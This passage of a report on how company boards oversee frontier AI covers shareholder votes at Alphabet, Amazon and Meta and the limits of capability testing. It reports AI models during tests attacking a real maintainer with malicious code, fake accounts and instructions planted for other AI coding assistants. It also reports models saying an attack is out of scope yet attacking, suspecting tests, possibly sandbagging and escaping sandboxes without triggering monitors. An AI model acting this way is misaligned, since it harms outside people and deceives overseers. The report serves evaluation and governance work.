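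Suppose the evaluator in the invented company, who stopped her tests early, worked at Google. If her model scored below the alert threshold, the published procedure would not require a response plan, and no published rule would require her doubts to be reported beyond the launch forum. A plan to let staff use the model would not necessarily trigger a closer look either. For misuse, Google DeepMind requires an acceptable level of remaining risk only before external release.

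### The proposals and the votes

Most of the votes on board oversight of AI, or on AI risk in general, have taken place at Alphabet and Amazon. PRI, an investor network backed by the United Nations, publishes the text and results of many of these proposals. All the proposals in the table failed.

| Company and year | Proponent | Request | Company's reply | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, 2024 | Trillium Asset Management | Make the audit committee responsible for AI and for carrying out Google's AI Principles | Opposed | 7.4% |
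| Amazon, 2024 | AFL-CIO | Create a committee of independent directors on AI and human rights | Opposed | Rejected |
| Amazon, 2025 | AFL-CIO | Commission an outside assessment of how the board oversees AI's risks to human rights | Opposed | 10.3% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | SHARE, for a Canadian church pension plan | Make the audit committee responsible for AI risks, including those to human rights | The full board oversees AI, with help from existing committees | 3.7% |

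The 2024 proposal to Amazon from the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American trade unions, would have done the most to inform directors. It would have authorised the company's new committee to meet employees and customers and to hire independent experts, according to the text published by PRI. Isaiah Thomas, a former warehouse worker, argued for the proposal, saying that an algorithm set the pace of work and that AI robots could create new dangers, 404 Media reported. Amazon's board opposed all 14 outside proposals that year and said that some reflected a "fundamental lack of understanding" of its business, according to GeekWire's *Amazon shareholder proposals on warehouse and union issues lead voting but fail*.

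Amazon's shareholders also voted in 2026 on a proposal for an AI advisory council for workers. The proposal won 0.001% of the vote, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, interprets the result as shareholders' reluctance to overrule boards. But even unpopular proposals usually do far better, so something unusual about how this one reached the meeting may partly explain the result.

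Proposals about particular uses of AI, or about the data used to train it, have often done better. The companies opposed these too.

| Company and year | Proponent | Request | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2024 | National Legal and Policy Center | Report on the risks of improper use of data in AI | About 36% |
| Alphabet, 2025 and 2026 | National Legal and Policy Center | The same | 12.4%, then 12.3% |
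| Meta, 2025 and 2026 | National Legal and Policy Center | The same | 9.9%, then 10.2% |
| Alphabet, 2025 | SHARE | Independent assessment of how AI-driven advertising affects human rights | 14.3% |
| Alphabet, 2025 | Inspire Investing | Report on AI bias against religious or political views | 0.5% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Vancity Investment Management | Outside assessment of how to reduce AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% |

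The National Legal and Policy Center is a conservative group, and SHARE often works with churches and pension funds, so interest in AI oversight is not limited to one side of politics. Alphabet opposed Vancity's proposal, arguing that its policies and testing were already adequate. In 2025, its staff had completed more than 350 exercises in which they tried to make its models produce harmful content.

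Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. Investors may have lost interest, but there were also more proposals in 2026 than ever before, and some were for measures that few investors wanted.

### Taking out the founders' votes

The vote results at Alphabet and Meta understate support for the proposals among ordinary shareholders, because both companies' founders hold special shares with ten votes each. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control 52.7% of Alphabet's votes, and Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61% of Meta's, so they can defeat any proposal. Anthropic's founders will be able to do the same if they vote together.

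Support among the other holders can be estimated as *s* / (1 − *f*), where *s* is the fraction of all votes that supported the proposal and *f* is the fraction that insiders cast. This assumes that every insider voted against the proposal, so all the support came from the other holders, who cast a fraction 1 − *f* of the votes.

*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's official results, reports that SHARE's proposal on the audit committee received 3.73% of the 12.37 billion votes cast. The special Class B shares carry 8.36 billion votes, or 67.6% of that total if their holders used them all. At most about 11.5% of the other votes therefore supported the proposal (0.0373 / (1 − 0.676) ≈ 0.115).

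Here *f* is Class B's share of the votes cast, which is higher than its 58.9% share of all available votes because many ordinary holders did not vote. Using 0.589 by mistake would give only 9.1%.

The 11.5% is a maximum, because support among ordinary holders was lower if some Class B holders supported the proposal or did not vote. Page and Brin do not own all the Class B shares. If only the two founders are counted as certain opponents, *f* is about 0.605 and support among everyone else is 9.4%.

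The same method puts support for the 2026 proposal on AI data at 37.6%, close to the 36% that a similar proposal won in 2024 at Microsoft, where every share has one vote. The two companies have different shareholders and the votes were 18 months apart, but the similarity suggests the estimate is realistic. At Meta, the proposal won 10.2% of the vote, which implies at least 26% support among other shareholders if Zuckerberg cast all his votes against it.

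Founders' votes explain some defeats but not others. A 2026 proposal to give every Alphabet share one vote received 31.1% of the total and an estimated 96% of the votes outside Class B, so the founders alone defeated it. SHARE's proposal for reorganising Alphabet's board would have lost heavily even without the founders' votes.

### Keeping a proposal off the ballot

A company can exclude a shareholder proposal that breaks the SEC's rules, for example because it deals with the company's ordinary business. For decades, companies that wanted to exclude a proposal asked the SEC's staff whether they objected, and the staff in effect decided the dispute. In January 2024, the staff refused to let Apple and Disney exclude AFL-CIO proposals for reports on AI.

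The SEC has since become more favourable to companies. In February 2025 its staff withdrew guidance that had made it harder for companies to exclude proposals on major social issues. In November 2025 the staff announced that they would stop reviewing most requests to exclude proposals for the coming season. Companies still had to give notice of their reasons, but a proponent who disagreed would generally have to sue, which costs far more than writing to the SEC.

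Amazon's record suggests that review by the SEC's staff mattered. In 2025 Amazon tried to exclude 12 proposals on all subjects. The staff agreed with it on five, proponents withdrew three, and four went to a vote. In 2026 Amazon gave notice that it would exclude seven, and none went to a vote, though it may have chosen stronger cases that year. Glass Lewis found that Alphabet filed one notice in each year and Meta went from two to none, so there was no general rush to exclude proposals.

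Founders' votes can also keep a proposal from coming back. Under thresholds the SEC adopted in 2020, a company can exclude a proposal on substantially the same subject for about three years if the last one received less than 5% on its first vote, 15% on its second or 25% on a later one. SHARE's proposal received less than 5%. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* predicts that the proposal on AI data will qualify again in 2027, but it won only about 12% on its second vote, below the 15% threshold. Alphabet may therefore be able to exclude it, although more than a third of the votes outside Class B appear to have supported it.

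### Does AI need its own committee?

SHARE and its allies argue that nobody on Alphabet's board is clearly responsible for AI's effects on people. The board gave its audit committee oversight of civil and human rights in 2020 but removed that responsibility in October 2025, when Alphabet was spending tens of billions of dollars a year on AI. SHARE also points to lawsuits, including a $68 million settlement over claims that Google Assistant recorded private conversations without consent. It argues that a committee assigned to these risks would monitor them continuously and hear about problems sooner.

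Alphabet's directors reply that AI affects almost everything the company does, so the whole board should oversee it. They say broad charters let committees respond as new risks appear, and that the board's technical knowledge makes detailed instructions unnecessary.

The board's point about breadth is reasonable, since a committee for AI at Google would overlap with nearly every other committee. But when ten directors share a duty, each can easily leave it to the others, especially when it means reading long test reports. Much of the board's technical knowledge also belongs to people who cannot oversee management independently. Alphabet cites Page, Brin and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, none of whom it classifies as independent. The board's chair, John Hennessy, is an independent director and a distinguished computer scientist. He does not sit on the risk committee, but he can attend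 its meetings because Alphabet opens committee meetings to all directors.

SHARE's proposal to give Alphabet's audit committee oversight of AI could repeat Boeing's experience with aircraft safety, with the committee discussing dangerous capabilities only briefly after the accounts. Glass Lewis suggests that investors may have worried about overloading audit committees. A stronger proposal would ask for a separate committee with time, technical advice and direct access to evaluators. The AFL-CIO's 2024 request to Amazon came closer to this.

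### What the proposals have changed

None of these proposals passed. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* credits SHARE's proposal with prompting Alphabet to create the Risk and Compliance Committee, but the dates do not support this. The proposal criticises changes that Alphabet made in October 2025, the month it created the committee, so SHARE must have finished writing it after those changes.

A lawsuit is a much more likely cause of Alphabet's separate board committee for risk and compliance than Trillium's 2024 proposal. In 2025 Alphabet settled a case in which shareholders accused its leaders of exposing the company to antitrust liability. It promised to create the committee and to spend $500 million over ten years on compliance. Boeing's safety committee similarly gained new duties and reports through a settlement with shareholders. Trillium's proposal may have drawn the Alphabet board's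 attention to AI, but there is no public evidence that it affected the decision to create the committee.

Votes don't fully measure a proposal's influence, because a company may privately agree to a change if the proponent withdraws the proposal. Proposals also force boards to explain themselves. Alphabet's reply to SHARE is one of its fuller public accounts of how directors oversee AI, and in it the company admits that the new committee deals with AI only as needed.

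Investors could make better use of shareholder proposals by asking how test results reach the board. A proposal could request a short yearly statement of which directors received the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, whether they received them before each release, and whether they also heard from staff who disagreed. This would leave the board free to organise its own committees and would reveal nothing that could help an attacker.

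## When a developer's own tests understate what its model can do

Sometimes nobody at a company knows what its model can do, but most arrangements for informing a board assume that somebody does and that the hard part is getting this knowledge to the directors. If Alphabet published a yearly list of the directors who had seen its test results, shareholders would know who had seen the results but not whether the results were right.

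A model that succeeds in a capability evaluation can do the task, at least under the conditions of the test. A failure shows only that the model did not do the task that time, with those tools and in the time allowed. This is why OpenAI treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Some errors raise scores instead. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that every model in one analysis of its cyber evaluations sometimes tried to cheat, and a successful cheat can earn a model credit for a skill it lacks. Testers can check a suspicious success by reading the transcript, but they have no such record of an ability that never appeared.

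### The same model with a better setup

In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test in which a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzles by trying things. With a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, it scored 100%, which ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, verified.

The standard score is better for comparing developers, because none of them can gain an advantage by tailoring the test to their own model. The adapted score better indicates how dangerous a model is, since a criminal would also tailor the setup. If the same gap appeared in a hacking test, a board that saw only the standard score would badly underestimate what the model can do.

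Much of elicitation is this kind of tailoring. Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute regards scaffolding as a key factor in advancing AI systems' abilities.

More tools don't always help, though. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. An earlier version of Astra solved 46 without web access and 49 with it. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved 46 either way. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, fell from 26 to 21 with web access, mainly because it made a sign error early in a set of linked problems. Each agent attempted the set only once with the web and once without, so some of these differences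 may be due to chance.

One of Opus's physics failures happened because, in the run with web access, it kept reaching a limit on how much it could write and never produced a valid answer. It solved the same problem in the run without web access. In a table of scores, this failure looks the same as a wrong answer.

### What a hundred failures cannot rule out

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 100 independent attempts to break into a simulated hospital network, and all of them fail. At 95% confidence, the model's true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. If that rate is *p*, the chance of 100 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which equals 0.05 when *p* is about 0.03. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same figure.

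Suppose the true success rate is 2% per attempt. An attacker who makes 100 attempts has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once, but there is a 13% chance that the model would have failed all 100 of the evaluator's attempts.

If the model fails every attempt in a test, the board might read that it "could not break into the network". If it succeeds twice in 100 attempts, the board might read that it "succeeded in only 2% of attempts". Both statements accurately report the test, and most directors would find them reassuring. But both omit how many attempts an attacker could make, and the first also omits how many the evaluator made.

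| Failures in a row | Highest plausible success rate per attempt | Chance that an attacker with 100 attempts succeeds at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

Giving a model more attempts may be cheap. In *TheoPhysEval*, Astra with web access cost about $2.30 per problem, so 3,000 attempts at that price would cost about $7,000. A six-hour attack on a simulated network would cost much more, but a company that spends billions on computing could still afford many attempts.

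These calculations assume that each attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. If a broken tool made all 100 attempts fail, the evaluator in effect has only one result, and the 3% limit is too low. An average success rate of 2% could also mean that the model always breaks into two networks in every hundred and never into the others. Repeating the attack on one network would then not help, but an attacker who tried a hundred different networks would probably get into some. Directors therefore need to know whether the evaluator repeated one task or varied it.

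### When the answer key is wrong

Chandra and colleagues at first marked several of Astra's correct answers as wrong. When they went back to the physicists who had set the problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' solutions. Astra's answers matched the solutions once the physicists had corrected them. The one problem it still failed was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, which no other agent solved either.

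As models become more capable than the people who write a test's reference answers, a model's disagreement with those answers becomes weaker evidence that the model is wrong. If 6% of the reference answers are wrong, a flawless model will score 94%, however often the evaluator repeats the test.

The physicists had a professional interest in finding out who was right, but a team that wants to launch a model has less reason to recheck the model's failures on a hacking test. The scoring rule can also miss an ability the model has shown. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face held back data they had worked out how to generate, so a scorer that counted only submitted answers would have recorded a failure.

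### Claude Mythos 5 attacks a real software project

In July 2026, AISI found another gap between a score and a model's behaviour while running an exercise in which an agent has to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left the internet connected and switched off some of the models' safeguards to see everything they could do. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, which involved seven models. Claude Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

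In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the exercise. It made several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code, and planted instructions meant to trick other AI coding assistants. The maintainer refused, and AISI (2026) reports that nobody suffered real-world harm. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that its security team found the problem on 28 July after noticing unusual data transfers out of its research systems. A score for retrieving the protected data would not have revealed the attack.

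Anthropic's published risk ratings had given little indication of this. In April, its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the overall risk from Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5, as very low, though higher than for earlier models. The *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low rather than very low". Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests.

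The incident does not prove the April rating wrong. One maintainer turned the attack away, so it was not a catastrophe, and AISI said its test conditions did not reflect how customers use Mythos 5. But a director could not have judged from the words "very low" whether nine runs in 43 was surprising. The underlying rate is also uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%.

Anthropic also undercounted its own incidents. On 30 July it disclosed that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts had found three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company found a fourth in August, when staff assembling transcripts for METR came across a set that the scan had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further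 cases of similar severity.

### What AISI learned by replaying the attack

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI's researchers did not know at first when the agent had understood that its actions were real. To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, went back to just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. On a long task, software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary, from which the model continues. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, each suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise or that the internet was real. They then simulated everything that followed.

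After about four additions, when asked, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when the researchers let it continue the task, it attacked in every observed sample, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. A developer that only asked the model about its intentions would have got the wrong answer about whether it would attack.

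Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in a kind of motivated reasoning, favouring whatever conclusion let it finish the task. For example, the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, and the model often took this as evidence that the maintainer was an AI agent, although a human programmer who uses such assistants would have the same file.

The researchers then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to see how often each would try to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

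| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

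Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but a board should not find it equally reassuring for both models. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it met or expected practical obstacles, so it might attack where attacking was easier. Opus 4.8 often ran out of room for its working record, and the researchers warn that its rate might have been higher in a longer test.

### Models that suspect a test

Anthropic's newer models attacked much less than Mythos 5 but were much more likely to suspect that the exercise was testing their conduct. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues cannot say how much of the drop in attacks came from better alignment and how much from the models' suspicion that they were being tested.

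Test awareness can also inflate results. In 89% of its runs, Astra correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. A model may attack more readily in a setting it has identified as fake than in real use, so Astra's 32% could be too high.

The problem had grown by December. In AISI's tests of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. AISI reported this figure in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), and the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 also reported it in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

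Suppose a model behaves well in 100 scenarios but suspects it is being tested in 96 of them. Only the other four are direct evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. By the same calculation as before, four good results out of four are compatible with bad behaviour up to 53% of the time. The 96 are still useful if the model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test, but the developer has to show that it does.

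cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, argues that Anthropic has not shown this for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity, and judged that in 43% of its automated audit transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these numbers, but cheema found little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Directors would need that estimate to know how far to discount a good result.

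### Refusal, deliberate underperformance and later improvement

These examples mostly concern what a model chooses to do, but its choices can also hide what it is able to do. The simplest case is a refusal. A model trained to decline hacking requests may fail a hacking test because it refuses to try, and the result is poor evidence of what a criminal could do with the model after getting around that training. Evaluators should count refusals separately from failed attempts.

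A model might also try less hard than it could while appearing to cooperate, which researchers call sandbagging. It might do so if it had learned that a high score leads to restrictions or further training. Extra attempts would not help, because the model would hold back each time. Evaluators can check whether the model does much worse on a dangerous task than on harmless tasks that need the same skills, or whether an ability appears suddenly after a little extra training. Neither sign is conclusive, because ordinary safety training can produce both.

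Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, or the ability to act without being noticed. But it acknowledges that these capabilities may be stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than Anthropic believes. A board cannot become much more certain by asking the same team to repeat the assessment.

Even an accurate test result goes out of date. The developer may keep training the model after the test, and users may give it better tools. Users may also run many copies together, as in the attack on Hugging Face, and a test of a single agent would not show what a group can do.

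A lower price can have a similar effect even if the model doesn't change. If a criminal can afford 20 attempts at a task with a 2% success rate, the chance of at least one success is about 33%. If the price falls by four-fifths, they can afford 100 attempts, and the chance rises to about 87%. A board that approved the model at the old price would have reason to review it again.

### What a board could ask for

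Directors could ask for an error range with every important score. Astra's 49 correct answers out of 50 would come with a range of about 89% to 99.9% for similar problems. For a dangerous task, the report should also give an attacker's chance of success over a realistic number of attempts. For the clean hospital test, the report would replace "the model could not break into the network" with a statement one line longer: "no successes in 100 attempts; a rate of up to 3% remains plausible, which would give an attacker with 100 attempts a 95% chance".

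Directors could also ask how hard the evaluators tried. Useful facts include who built the scaffolding, how many runs ended because of a technical limit, and whether the evaluators gave the model extra training to draw out the skill being tested. The most informative fact is whether the score was still rising when they stopped. If a model succeeds in 5% of attempts after two hours, 10% after four and 15% after six, the six-hour score mostly reflects the time allowed.

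Outside replication means someone else repeats the test, preferably with scaffolding they built themselves. Replication depends on the access the company allows, but even preparing for outsiders can help. Anthropic found its fourth incident because it was gathering transcripts for METR. Chandra and colleagues published their problems and test configuration so that others could rerun the test.

Finally, directors could keep a record of past forecasts and compare them with results. Before each new model, the evaluators would predict a range for its score on every major test, with 80% confidence. If they are well calibrated, about one score in ten should land above its range. If four out of ten do, the board should expect the next forecast to be too low as well, because a well-calibrated team would see this only about 1% of the time if the tests are independent.

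Forecasts are useful only if the company states in advance what result would change its decision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 does not cross the company's second threshold for biological weapons, which concerns replacing rare experts, but complains that Anthropic did not say what number would have crossed it. In one exercise, graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submitted work without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. A board can't tell whether 15 days is close to the threshold unless the number was fixed beforehand.

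### How far better reports would help

Each request deals with some errors and misses others, and nobody can know in advance what the best attacker will think of. If OpenAI had run the standard ARC-AGI-3 test a thousand times, the error range around 70.3% would have been very narrow and still excluded 100%. Directors would have learned from a description of the elicitation that the setup was generic, but not how much higher Astra could score.

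Replication works well against one team's mistakes, such as a wrong answer key or a missed set of transcripts, but it helps less when every team has the same problem. For example, Mythos 5.2 also suspected the tests run by AISI, a very experienced outside tester. Forecasts can correct for a team that always guesses low, but Anthropic's *Risk Report* warns that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow, which would make the past record a poor guide.

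A developer can check its tests against what a model does in real work, where the model has less reason to suspect that it is being evaluated. But this check depends on monitoring, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the weakest of AISI's simulated sandboxes, 45% of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without triggering an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor in that test had access to the model's actions but not its reasoning.

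Mythos 5.2 refused to attempt the escape in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes happened in about 16% of all runs. A manager could accurately report either that figure or 45%, the rate among runs in which the model tried. The 16% figure describes how the model behaved across the whole test, but the 45% figure matters more if the board wants to know what would happen once the model had decided to try. Directors could not learn from an error range around either number that the other existed, and managers who filter reports could choose the more comfortable one.

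By making these requests, the invented company's directors would have learned that 3 successes in 20 attempts were consistent with a true success rate of anywhere from about 5% to 36%, and that some failed attempts were still making progress after six hours. An outside team might have found a better setup and a higher rate. The directors still would not have known what the model could do at its best, but they would no longer have believed it was incapable of a serious attack.

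They could then have acted as though the model had crossed the company's top threshold until better evidence showed otherwise. OpenAI did something similar with Astra in August 2026, before it had confirmed the Critical rating. Such caution has drawbacks even when it is justified. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1, the generally available version of Mythos 5.1, and acknowledged that its filters would still block some harmless requests.
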